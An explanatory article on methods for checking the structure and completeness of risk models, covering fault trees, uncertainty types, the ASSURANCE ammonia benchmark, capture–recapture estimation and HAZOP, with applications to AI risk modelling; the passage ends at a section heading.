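# Methods for checking the structure and completeness of risk models

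## What can be wrong with a risk model besides its numbers?

A risk model describes how an activity could cause harm. It is a set of scenarios, each a sequence of events or conditions that leads from a hazard (a source of danger) to harm, with a likelihood and a size of harm for each scenario. The nuclear and aerospace industries developed the approach in the mid-twentieth century, and chemical plants, banks and insurers also use forms of it. More recently, researchers have begun to build risk models of advanced AI systems, where the hazard might be a system's skill at writing malicious software and the harm a year's losses from cyber attacks. Regulation adds to the demand for such models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from its signatories but, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI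 Risk Modeling*, does not define the term.

A large literature, from failure statistics to methods for questioning experts, deals with getting the numbers in a risk model right. But before estimating any numbers, an analyst draws a boundary around the system, picks scenarios, splits them into steps and decides how the steps depend on one another. These choices make up the model structure and determine what the numbers refer to, so if the structure is wrong, good estimates will not correct the result.

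### Three questions and a catch-all

The standard definition comes from two risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

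They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same risk whenever their products match. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and plot the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Since nobody knows the frequencies exactly, that curve should be a family of curves.

A risk model's results depend on its list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same frequencies to the same scenarios, but their formalism does not generate the scenarios. Critics had already raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents. They argued that the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite, so they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of.

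One of Kaplan and Garrick's two answers to the problem of incompleteness was that every alternative to building reactors needs a risk analysis too. Those analyses will be just as incomplete, they argued, so incompleteness is no reason to prefer one option over another. This holds only if the analyses are about equally incomplete, which seems unlikely when one option is a new technology and the other a familiar one.

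Their other answer was to add a category, s₍N+1₎, for all scenarios not otherwise on the list. This makes the list complete by definition, but the analyst must give the new category a probability, like any other entry. The analyst has some evidence for this, because a scenario that had already happened would have its own entry, so none in this category has happened yet. The analyst can then estimate the category's probability using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

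How much an analyst can infer from a clean record depends on its length. If unlisted events occur at random at a constant rate, and the analyst starts with no view about that rate, then after T years without one the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/T a year. A thousand reactor-years would put the limit at about once in 330 years. Three years of experience with an AI system would put it at once a year, which rules out very little, and the system in use next year may be far more capable than the one that produced the record. A clean record also doesn't show how much damage an unlisted event would do, so the catch-all entry in the risk table remains mostly blank.

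### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts usually draw scenarios as trees. To draw an event tree, they start from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and work forward, adding a fork wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Each path through the forks is one scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives its likelihood.

A fault tree runs the other way, from the unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The analyst joins the causes with AND gates (the outcome requires all of them) and OR gates (any one is enough). The Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

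A small change in a model's logic can alter its result more than any plausible error in its data. For example, *NUREG-1855* (revised in 2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, notes that analysts may not know whether a plant needs one working pump or two to get through a particular accident. In an invented case, a plant has two pumps, and each fails independently once in 100 demands. If one pump is enough, cooling fails only when both pumps fail, which is one time in 10,000. If the plant needs both, cooling fails about one time in 50. The same failure data therefore give answers that differ by a factor of about 200.

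### Parameter, structural and completeness uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers inside a given structure, such as how often a pump fails. A risk model can also have structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the structure itself represents the world correctly, such as whether the plant needs one pump or two. The NRC calls this "model uncertainty" and applies the term where several modelling approaches exist and none is clearly more correct than the rest. Sometimes the choice between approaches affects only a probability and not the structure, so the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not sharp.

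Completeness is how fully a model's scenarios cover the ways serious harm could happen, and completeness uncertainty is doubt about what they leave out. An omitted scenario is also a structural fault, but it deserves a separate name because nothing in the model can represent the doubt about it. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, the analysts may have judged a contributor to risk negligible, or the profession may not have agreed on a method, as with the effects of ageing and poor organisation. Other omissions remain because nobody has recognised that the failure mechanism exists.

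Analysts can handle some of these doubts much better than others. For parameters, they have a mature technique, which is to put a probability distribution on each input and carry it through the calculation. For structural doubts, the usual practice, according to the NRC, is to pick one approach and then check how much the result changes under the alternatives. Known omissions call for a bounding calculation, a deliberately pessimistic estimate meant to show that the missing item could not matter. For unknown omissions, the NRC offers no calculation and relies on other protections, such as safety margins. Unless told otherwise, readers should therefore assume that a 90% interval around a risk model's output covers only parameter uncertainty.

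### An invented example: AI-assisted fraud

Imagine a risk model of criminals who use an AI system to defraud companies. All the figures here are made up. The analyst expects 100 attempts a year. An attempt must pass three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each conditional on the step before, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected annual loss is

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × $5 million = $10 million

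Now suppose one of the probabilities should be twice as high. The expected loss becomes $20 million. An error of that size matters, and careful elicitation (structured questioning of experts to obtain estimates) is a sensible remedy.

Suppose instead that all the numbers are right but the analyst has overlooked a second pathway, in which criminals attack a shared payment provider rather than individual companies. They make 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.05 chance of success, and each success costs $40 million. This pathway adds 20 × 0.05 × $40 million = $40 million, bringing the true expected loss to $50 million.

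Better elicitation does not help here, because none of the questions put to the experts concerns the payment provider. It can even make people more confident in a wrong result. Suppose the experts at first put the third step anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, so the model yields a range of $5 million to $20 million. If excellent elicitation narrows their estimate to between 0.09 and 0.11, the range shrinks to $9 million to $11 million, but the true figure is outside both ranges. An expert might happen to mention the payment provider, but the model's structure would still have to be changed to include it.

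The omission distorts the total and also leads a defender who trusts the model to spend money in the wrong place. Halving the success rate on the listed pathway saves $5 million a year, while halving it on the missing one saves $20 million. Kaplan and Garrick's complaint about single numbers also applies here. No fraud in the original model costs more than $5 million, but with the second pathway included and attempts assumed independent, the chance of at least one $40 million loss in a year is about 64%.

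### How researchers build risk models of AI

Current quantitative work on AI follows the same pattern at larger scale. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, December 2025) applies the Kaplan and Garrick triplet to AI and divides the work into scenario building and risk estimation. According to the paper, the published sets of AI scenarios are not yet comprehensive, since most deal with a single domain and do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), by an overlapping team at the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a full procedure developed on cyber attacks that use large language models.

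The modellers first choose representative scenarios. In their example, crossing types of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable states) with types of target and types of attack gives 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, favour those with a historical record, and look for cases where AI would help attackers most, adding a few novel elements for variety. They then break each remaining scenario into a chain of steps and assign four kinds of quantity: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

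The team next estimates every quantity for a world without AI assistance, using past frequencies and incident reports. Experts then judge how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve test problems up to a stated difficulty. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of annual harm. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cyber security, and such people are rare. Murray and colleagues have therefore also tried language models as stand-in experts. They say they gave up some breadth to make the scenarios detailed enough to be credible.

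Adding detail to a model can also make it less complete. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know, including routes that nobody has written down. Once the analyst splits the question into named routes, the estimate leaves out the unnamed ones. Network models of the kind Murray and colleagues use normally include a "leak" term for this, the probability that the outcome comes about by a route not in the diagram. The term is similar to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity.

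They tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities that a cyber security expert was to assess, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert, and the test covered only false numbers in a structure that the expert was given. One could test the review of structure similarly by deleting a step or a whole scenario and checking whether the reviewer notices.

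### Where an analyst has room to choose

The table lists six structural choices that nearly every risk model requires, and ways each could lower or raise the fraud estimate.

| Choice | Ways to a lower figure | Ways to a higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the system | Count only fraud committed through the developer's own service, not through copies that others have modified | Count every fraud in which AI played any part, including those that would have happened anyway |
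| Losses counted | Count stolen money only | Add investigation costs, distress and lost trust, at generous prices |
| Scenarios kept | Keep only what has happened before | Keep every vivid possibility, and count overlapping ones twice |
| Time horizon | Stop after 12 months | Run to ten years with growing attacks and unchanged defences |
| Dependencies | Treat steps as unrelated, although a criminal skilled enough for one is probably skilled enough for the next | Assume that success at one step guarantees the rest |
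| Cut-off for small risks | Split a large scenario into variants, each too small to keep | Give every speculative variant a minimum probability above zero |

The cut-off is perhaps the easiest to overlook. If the analyst discards every scenario worth less than $1 million a year, the model loses thirty variants worth $500,000 each. Together they come to $15 million a year, more than the original fraud model's total.

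Murray and colleagues faced most of these choices, and they disclose how they made them. Their cyber models count economic damage in dollars and cover the next 12 months. They use this horizon to justify a selection of scenarios that they admit leans towards the historically common. They leave out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although one would expect an easier crime to attract more criminals. Several of these decisions, including the missing leak term, tend to lower the estimate. The stated reasons are simplicity, cost and scarce data, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted a low figure, but a developer who did want one could make the same decisions and give the same reasons.

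A motivated structural choice is a choice of boundary, scenario or logic influenced by the result someone wants. The person making it may not be lying or even aware of the influence. For example, an analyst might respond to an alarming total by rechecking the assumptions and finding one that looks too pessimistic, but send off a comfortable total without rechecking. This bias is hard to identify because each assumption is defensible on its own, and the bias lies in which ones were rechecked. Jackson and colleagues note that leading AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. Other organizations may have incentives to exaggerate risk, such as a firm that sells fraud protection or a research group whose funding depends on public concern.

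Analysts often leave risk models incomplete just to economize. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a keynote speech to a conference of risk analysts, Garrick (2018) named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He said the profession knows how to do more complete assessments but too often doesn't do them because regulations don't require it. He was speaking mainly of nuclear power, the industry with the longest practice in these methods.

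For AI, the broadest recent discussion of such problems took place at a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cyber security, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, which Jackson and colleagues wrote up in 2026. They aimed to produce a structured list of open questions, without trying to settle them. The workshop covered catastrophic misuse of AI in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, plus some forms of loss of control over AI systems. The write-up blends the participants' views with the organisers' own later analysis, so it is better evidence of what informed people worry about than of how common each fault is. The organisers have also worked on these methods themselves. Murray is one of them, and the paper compares his team's procedure with a rival approach that Jackson helped to devise. They describe these early choices about structure as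 hard to revisit, and they report that the field has no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

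## How much do risk analyses miss, and can the gap be measured?

Nobody can count what a risk model leaves out by studying the model alone, because that would require a complete list to compare it against, which the analyst doesn't have. But researchers can ask several teams to analyse the same plant and see how much their results differ. Engineers call this a benchmark exercise. European researchers have run several, including a particularly detailed one on a storage facility for ammonia, a toxic gas used to make fertiliser.

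### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European organisations separately analysed the risks at the same site in a project called ASSURANCE. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The site was real, though the organisers hid its identity and invented its surroundings. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to load and unload. Every team received the same documents, visited the plant once and could ask its staff questions.

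Each team first drew up its own list of hazards. Some used HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design part by part, using guide words to prompt possible deviations. Others reasoned backwards from an escape of ammonia to its causes, or worked from checklists based on past accidents. Most then dropped the scenarios in the lowest damage category, however frequent they were. The resulting sets of scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important events. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that no team had missed a scenario that mattered to people outside the site.

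This result is encouraging, but it comes from a familiar kind of plant, where nearly all serious accidents are escapes of the same gas. The researchers could only compare the teams' lists with each other, so they could not have detected a hazard that all seven teams missed. They warn against extending the finding to accident prevention in general, because the techniques differ greatly in the hazards and preventive measures they identify.

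The organisers then gave everyone the same eleven accidents to assess, so that omitted scenarios could no longer explain any disagreement. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The table shows the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates for five of the accidents. The last column shows the same ratio after the organisers set some of the inputs to the same values for everyone.

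| Event | Highest estimate: once in | Lowest estimate: once in | Ratio | Ratio with common inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a 4-inch pipe | 1,400 years | 17,000 years | 12 | 19 |
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 2,500 years | 50 million years | 20,000 | 6 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 170 years | 240,000 years | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 270 years | 6.7 million years | 25,000 | 14,000 |
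| Rupture of a truck's tank | 4.3 million years | 670 million years | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, for example, most of the disagreement came from decisions about the boundary of the system. The teams' failure rates per metre of pipe differed by little more than a factor of two, but one team counted 10 metres of pipe and others counted 800 or 900. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was in use all year.

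Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of this to the exercise, because the teams had little contact with plant staff and the scenarios were ambiguously worded. An analyst working for the plant would presumably find out how long the pipe is. The organisers therefore set the length at 10 metres and the time in use at 8,000 hours a year, and the teams recalculated. Their new estimates for the 10-inch pipe agreed to within a factor of six. Most of the other spreads also shrank, but the spread for the truck's tank grew about twentyfold.

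The spread in estimates for the truck unloading arm hardly changed because of how one team had analysed the failure. It split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still connected, a flange (the joint between two pipes) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three, and its guesses dominated the total. Lauridsen and colleagues treat this estimate as an exceptionally pessimistic outlier and note that the others agree fairly well. At ten deliveries a year, the pessimistic team expected one failure in about 5,000 deliveries, and the most optimistic team expected one in about 67 million. The second figure seems much harder to believe for a job that depends on a driver not pulling away too soon, so the outlier may have come from the team that omitted the fewest causes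 of failure.

The teams also disagreed about what an accident would involve. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the whole contents would enter the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would give way. Lauridsen and colleagues ranked the definition of the scenario as the most important source of disagreement, above failure data and the computer codes for gas clouds.

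Disagreements of this size can change decisions. Authorities may restrict building wherever a resident's yearly chance of being killed by the plant exceeds some limit. For a limit of one in 100,000, the teams' results implied restricted zones with average radii from 125 to 1,310 metres.

### Why the causes of disagreement are hard to separate

Lauridsen and colleagues tried to sort the disagreement into the usual three kinds of uncertainty: parameter, structural (which they call modelling uncertainty) and completeness. They were able to measure only parameter uncertainty.

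Researchers could measure structural uncertainty by feeding identical numbers into two models and comparing the outputs. This works only if the models take the same inputs, and the ASSURANCE teams' models did not. For example, a fault tree with a branch for a vehicle hitting the pipe needs a collision frequency, but a tree without that branch has nowhere to put one. The second tree doesn't necessarily omit collisions, because its team may have started from a general rate of pipe breaks that already includes them. At least one ASSURANCE team treated external impact this way.

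The researchers concluded that the distinction between structure and completeness was mainly of academic interest. They preferred the term "operational" uncertainty for everything that comes from the analyst's choices, such as the databases, the boundaries, the time available and national habit. A branch missing from the diagram therefore doesn't prove that the analysis omitted a cause. Readers also need to check the descriptions of the data sources, which may show where the cause was included.

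### Agreement on ranking

The six teams agreed more on how to rank the risks than on how large they were. By the researchers' count, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and four ranked the ship unloading arm first, though a fifth ranked it seventh out of eleven. Still, most of the teams would have given fairly similar advice to someone who wanted to know only where to spend money on safety.

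The seventh team gave very different advice because it counted the barriers that would have to fail before an accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies. Few barriers would have to fail before a truck's tank ruptured, so the team ranked this among the most likely events. The other six took account of how rarely a tank fails. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore object to counting barriers without also judging their quality.

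Agreement among the six teams is also weaker evidence than six independent confirmations, because they drew on overlapping sets of handbooks and failure databases. They sometimes took different numbers from the same source, but if a handbook leaves out a cause of failure, every team that relies on it may leave it out too.

### Other benchmark exercises

ASSURANCE followed a 1988–1990 exercise in which 11 teams from several European countries analysed major chemical hazards. In *ASSURANCE*, an early account of the project, Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall that the 11 teams' results also differed greatly. The earlier organisers could not examine the causes in enough detail, so ASSURANCE split the work into stages and compared the teams after each one.

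Perhaps the most useful result comes from a still earlier exercise, on the reliability of technical systems, which Aniello Amendola described in 1986 and Lauridsen and colleagues cite. Each team gave an error range for its own estimate, and these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. A client who hired only one team would have seen a modest margin of error, with no hint that another competent team's estimate would fall outside it. This is what one would expect if error ranges cover only uncertainty about the numbers within a given model structure.

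Results were no better for a newer technology. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, nine organisations studied the same imaginary hydrogen filling station. Two of them sorted their scenarios on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a red zone for unacceptable risks and a green zone for acceptable ones. One put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, while the other put all of its scenarios in the green zone. Part of this disagreement was only about labels, because the two had divided the axes of their grids differently. A local council reading either report would not have known that.

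The teams in the hydrogen exercise produced such different kinds of results that the organisers could hardly compare them, so they added a second round with four precisely defined leaks. Even then, estimates of the peak pressure from an explosion in the compressor building ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. This was probably because one team assumed the walls would give way early and release the pressure, while another assumed they would hold.

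### What people do with an "other" branch

Benchmark exercises compare analysts with one another. A psychological experiment can go further, because the experimenter knows exactly what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the classic experiment in 1978 as *Fault Trees* (reprinted 2012).

In one experiment, participants saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. A participant who noticed that branches were missing would add their share to "all other problems".

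Few participants who saw a pruned tree assigned nearly enough of the missing share to "other". Students who saw the full tree assigned 8% of failures to "other" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism combined. When these three branches were removed, "other" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. In a second pruned tree, which left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, it should have reached 61% but reached only 23%. Participants spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised "other" by only about half as much as they should have.

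The experimenters also found that splitting one branch into two increased its total share. The way an analyst draws the tree can therefore raise or lower an expert's estimates without anyone stating a false number. The result also casts doubt on Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category, at least when experts fill it in after seeing the listed scenarios, because they will probably put too little in it.

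Psychologists have since disagreed about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people do not think of causes they are not shown. The second is ambiguity, where people think of a dead battery but are unsure where it belongs, and file it under the starting system. The third is credibility, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If the problem is availability, an analyst could ask experts to list causes before they see the tree. If it is ambiguity, the analyst could define the branches more clearly, and if it is credibility, tell the experts that the tree may be incomplete.

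The experiment is a limited guide to professional review. Its participants were dividing up percentages, and reviewers who are looking for gaps might do better. On the other hand, the mechanics knew cars far better than anyone knows how a new AI system could cause harm.

### Checking after an accident

After an accident, investigators can check whether the plant's earlier risk analysis included the scenario that happened. This tests the analysis without relying on anyone's opinion of its completeness. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) report in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that such studies commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

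Park and colleagues give that figure in the abstract of a conference paper, without naming the studies or industries or giving the number of accidents. It may be sound, but readers cannot assess the evidence behind it. Any study that starts with accidents can also be expected to give risk analyses a poor score, even when the analyses were good.

If a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios and its analysts list 90, the analysis misses a tenth of the scenarios. If the owner then makes each listed scenario ten times less likely but does nothing about the other ten, the listed scenarios will cause, on average, nine accidents for every ten caused by the unlisted ones. An investigator who examines the accidents will report that the analysis missed just over half of them. A regulator judging the analysts' thoroughness should look at the share of scenarios missed, while a neighbour of the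 plant should care about the share of accidents missed, because it describes the danger that remains.

Hindsight can make a risk analysis look more complete than it was. Nearly every analysis of a chemical plant has an entry such as "loss of containment", and a generous investigator could count it as a prediction of almost any leak. A fair check needs a rule, set beforehand, for how specific an entry must be to count. The rule should probably require the entry to name the cause or the safeguard that failed, since an entry that names neither would not have helped anyone prevent the accident.

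Researchers can also compare an analysis with what happens afterwards. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, investigated how complete one procedure proved during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. By following a plant from the start, researchers can count small faults and near misses as well as disasters, so the evidence builds up faster. They can rarely test whether the analysis covers rare catastrophes, because one plant's history will hardly ever contain one.

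### Estimating the missing hazards from an overlap

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also be applied to hazards. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably took about half of the fish in the lake. To apply the method to hazards, analysts treat the hazards found by two teams as the two catches.

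Let the first team find n₁ hazards and the second n₂, with m in common. The first team caught a share m/n₂ of the hazards that the second team found. If it caught the same share of all hazards, then n₁/N = m/n₂, where N is the unknown total, and so

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves about ten that neither found. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by roughly ten either way.

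The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If there are 40 more hazards that neither team could have found, perhaps because both used the same textbook, the teams still find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The estimate stays at 60, but the true total is 100. The teams have missed 50 hazards instead of the estimated ten, and they can't detect the error from their lists alone.

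The estimate can fail even when every hazard has some chance of being found. If each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy hazards and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, the formula gives about 62 on average, although there are again 100 hazards. The total is too low because the easy hazards turn up on both lists and make the search look thorough. The formula can also give too high a total if the two teams deliberately cover different ground, because their lists will overlap little.

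Someone must also judge which hazards are the same, because teams can use different names and levels of detail, as the ASSURANCE teams did. If a strict judge accepts only 15 of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. An analyst who wanted a reassuring answer could lower the estimate by matching generously, and each match would look reasonable. Even a correct total would not show how serious the missing hazards are.

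Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s. Several inspectors read the same design document or piece of code separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects remain. The method suits this work because defects are numerous and fairly distinct, and because later testing shows how good the estimate was, a check that hazard analysts rarely get. The estimates have still tended to be too low, which is expected when some defects are harder to find than others.

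Overlap between two teams' findings is therefore better evidence that a search is incomplete than that it is complete. If two competent teams find few of the same risks, there are almost certainly more to find, unless the teams divided the search between them. If they find nearly all the same risks, they may have found nearly everything, or they may think alike and have missed the same risks.

### Trying these checks on AI

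An organiser could run a similar exercise on an AI system by giving several teams the same description of the system and its intended use, and asking each to list the ways it could lead to serious harm. No team would see another's list until all had finished. ASSURANCE suggests that the organiser should first define the boundary of the system, the period covered, and the exact meaning of each event that the teams will later have to estimate. Otherwise, one team may count copies of the model that other people have modified while another does not, and the organiser may take months to discover the difference.

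A test of completeness needs only lists of scenarios without numbers, which would take much less work to produce than full quantitative models. Independence between teams may be harder to achieve. People who study AI risk tend to read the same papers and start from the same catalogues of attacks. If two teams also ask the same language model for ideas, their lists will overlap for reasons unrelated to thoroughness. A team of fraud investigators or hospital managers might add more than another team of AI researchers.

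A second check is to compare scenario lists with records of real incidents. An organiser could freeze a list, collect the incidents that follow, and ask judges who did not write the list whether each incident is on it. If a serious incident is missing, the list had a gap. The check cannot show that a list is complete, because the worst scenarios may not have happened yet.

The records are uneven. The experts at the 2026 workshop worried about selective reporting, including by developers who publicise their successes but not their failures. Jackson and colleagues add that entries often omit which tools or AI capabilities were involved, and that it can be hard to tell how much the AI contributed. In cyber security, public lists of software flaws typically do not record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of damage also vary widely between sources. These weaknesses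 matter less for checking a list of scenarios than for checking its probabilities, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a scenario is missing.

### What a lower bound can and cannot support

The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A risk model adds up the harm from the scenarios on its list, so any missing scenarios could only increase the total. For AI, the list probably covers a small part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates still useful for finding the main pathways and comparing countermeasures, but less suited to setting thresholds or giving assurance that a system is safe, because these uses need an upper bound or a worst case.

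An incomplete risk model can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it complies with one. The invented fraud model from the previous section gave an expected loss of $10 million a year when the truth was $50 million. If a regulator's limit were $8 million, the model would be enough to show that the system exceeded it. If the limit were $20 million, the system would appear to comply when it did not.

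A result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. In ASSURANCE, estimates for a single event differed by factors of thousands, and an error of that size could easily outweigh several omissions. An analyst who calls a result a lower bound should therefore have to defend the estimates as well as the list.

An incomplete model can also make comparisons of countermeasures unreliable, because it shows no benefit from a measure that works only on a missing scenario, such as tighter security at the payment provider in the fraud example. It can still rank measures that act on the scenarios it includes, and the agreement on ranking in ASSURANCE gives some support for this use.

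## How does a HAZOP search for missing hazards, and can it be used on AI?

Comparing several teams' work can reveal gaps in a set of scenarios, but someone still has to find what is missing. The chemical industry relies heavily on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to do this. It is the guide-word method that some of the ASSURANCE teams used on the ammonia store.

### The procedure

The British company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new plant for phenol, an industrial chemical. ICI refined the procedure and applied it to all its processes. The first course open to outsiders was held in 1974, shortly after the disaster at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and it filled up.

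The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the usual procedure. Five to eight people take part, including the engineers who designed the process and its controls, the person who will run the plant, and an independent chair who knows the method well. They work from a diagram that shows the pipes, valves and instruments.

1. The team divides the plant into nodes, usually a length of pipe or a vessel.
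2. The designer explains the intent of the first node: what it should do, and under what conditions.
3. The team combines a parameter, such as flow or pressure, with a guide word. "More" and "flow" give the deviation "more flow".
4. The team looks for causes of the deviation, works out the consequences and considers whether the existing safeguards are good enough.
5. If they are not, the secretary records the problem and the name of the person who must deal with it. The team does not try to solve it in the meeting.
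6. After the last guide word, the team moves to the next node. When it has covered all the nodes in a section, it reviews the whole diagram with broader prompts, such as start-up, fire and computer failure.

The guide words "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" need little explanation. "As well as" means that the intended thing happens along with something extra, "part of" means that only some of it happens, and "other than" means that something different happens instead. "Early" and "late" are useful where the order of operations matters.

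### One pipe, worked through

The department's example is an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from the waste left after garages wash engines. One node is the pipe that carries this waste from a holding tank to a distillation column, where a heater boils it. The intent is to deliver the waste at a set rate. The first three rows of the table follow the department's worksheet, and the last three are invented additions.

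| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flow | Fault in the flow controller | Liquid floods the heater's outlet line and the column stops working | Fit an independent high-flow alarm |
| Less flow | Feed pump fails or a valve jams | The column gets hotter, but the temperature controller turns down the heat; not a problem | None |
| No flow | Same as for less flow | Same as for less flow | None |
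| Less flow | The pipe leaks | Kerosene spills near a gas furnace | Compare the flow at both ends and close the valve if they differ |
| As well as | Water arrives with the kerosene | The water turns to steam in the hot column and the pressure jumps | Drain water from the tank first |
| Other than | A garage sends petrol | More vapour forms than the condenser can handle | Test each delivery |

"Less flow" appears twice, once from a jammed valve, which is harmless because the controls compensate, and once from a leak, which could start a fire. The guide words lead the team to "less flow", but the team has to think of the causes itself. The department's worksheet lists a failed feed pump as a cause, although in its description of the plant the kerosene flows in by gravity. This is only a slip in a teaching example, but in a real study, a team that settled for a nonexistent pump might not go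 on to think of the leak.

The search for deviations is systematic because the team can count them, whereas nobody can make a similar count of causes. A plant with 40 nodes, five parameters and seven guide words has 40 × 5 × 7 = 1,400 combinations. Some make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", but the chair can check that the team has considered the rest. At three minutes each, all 1,400 would take 70 hours, or about 18 half-day sessions.

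Rushton, Gowers and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten oil and gas operators from the early 1990s. They consider HAZOP's coverage of deviations highly complete, but whether the team finds the hazards depends on its skill, because it may consider the right deviation and still not recognise a cause or a consequence. Primatech, a process safety firm, lists the lack of guidance on finding causes among the method's weaknesses.

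The overlap between guide words partly makes up for this, since a team often has more than one chance to find the same scenario. In the refinery example, the guide words include high pressure but not low pressure. When the column cools after a shutdown, it can suck in air through the condenser's vent, and the air may form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up. The team still finds this hazard under "reverse flow" at the condenser and recommends filling the column with nitrogen. But Rushton and colleagues warn that the repetition can bore people, who then suggest fewer causes.

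### Where a HAZOP tends to fall short

The air hazard arises only when the plant stops and starts again. A study can easily neglect these periods because a node's stated intent usually describes normal running. The department's example covers only normal operation, and the department acknowledges that a full study might recommend more changes. Rushton and colleagues found that companies varied in how they handled start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and judged some of their procedures deficient. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, notes that staff may have little practice in these operations and that a safety system may be switched off during them.

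Working one node at a time also makes it easy to miss interactions between nodes. A team could study deviations in pairs, but 1,400 deviations make 979,300 pairs, which would take about 49,000 hours at three minutes each. NOPSEMA suggests that freer "what if" questions may reveal interactions more easily, though in less detail. It also considers HAZOP less suitable for events that begin outside the process, such as a ship hitting a platform.

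*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) observes that HAZOP assumes problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. This is another limitation, because a factory can run exactly as designed and still poison a river with its normal waste. A good team may catch this example because the broader prompts at the end of a HAZOP include waste and noise, but the main grid does not prompt the team to look for it.

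### Measuring the quality of a HAZOP

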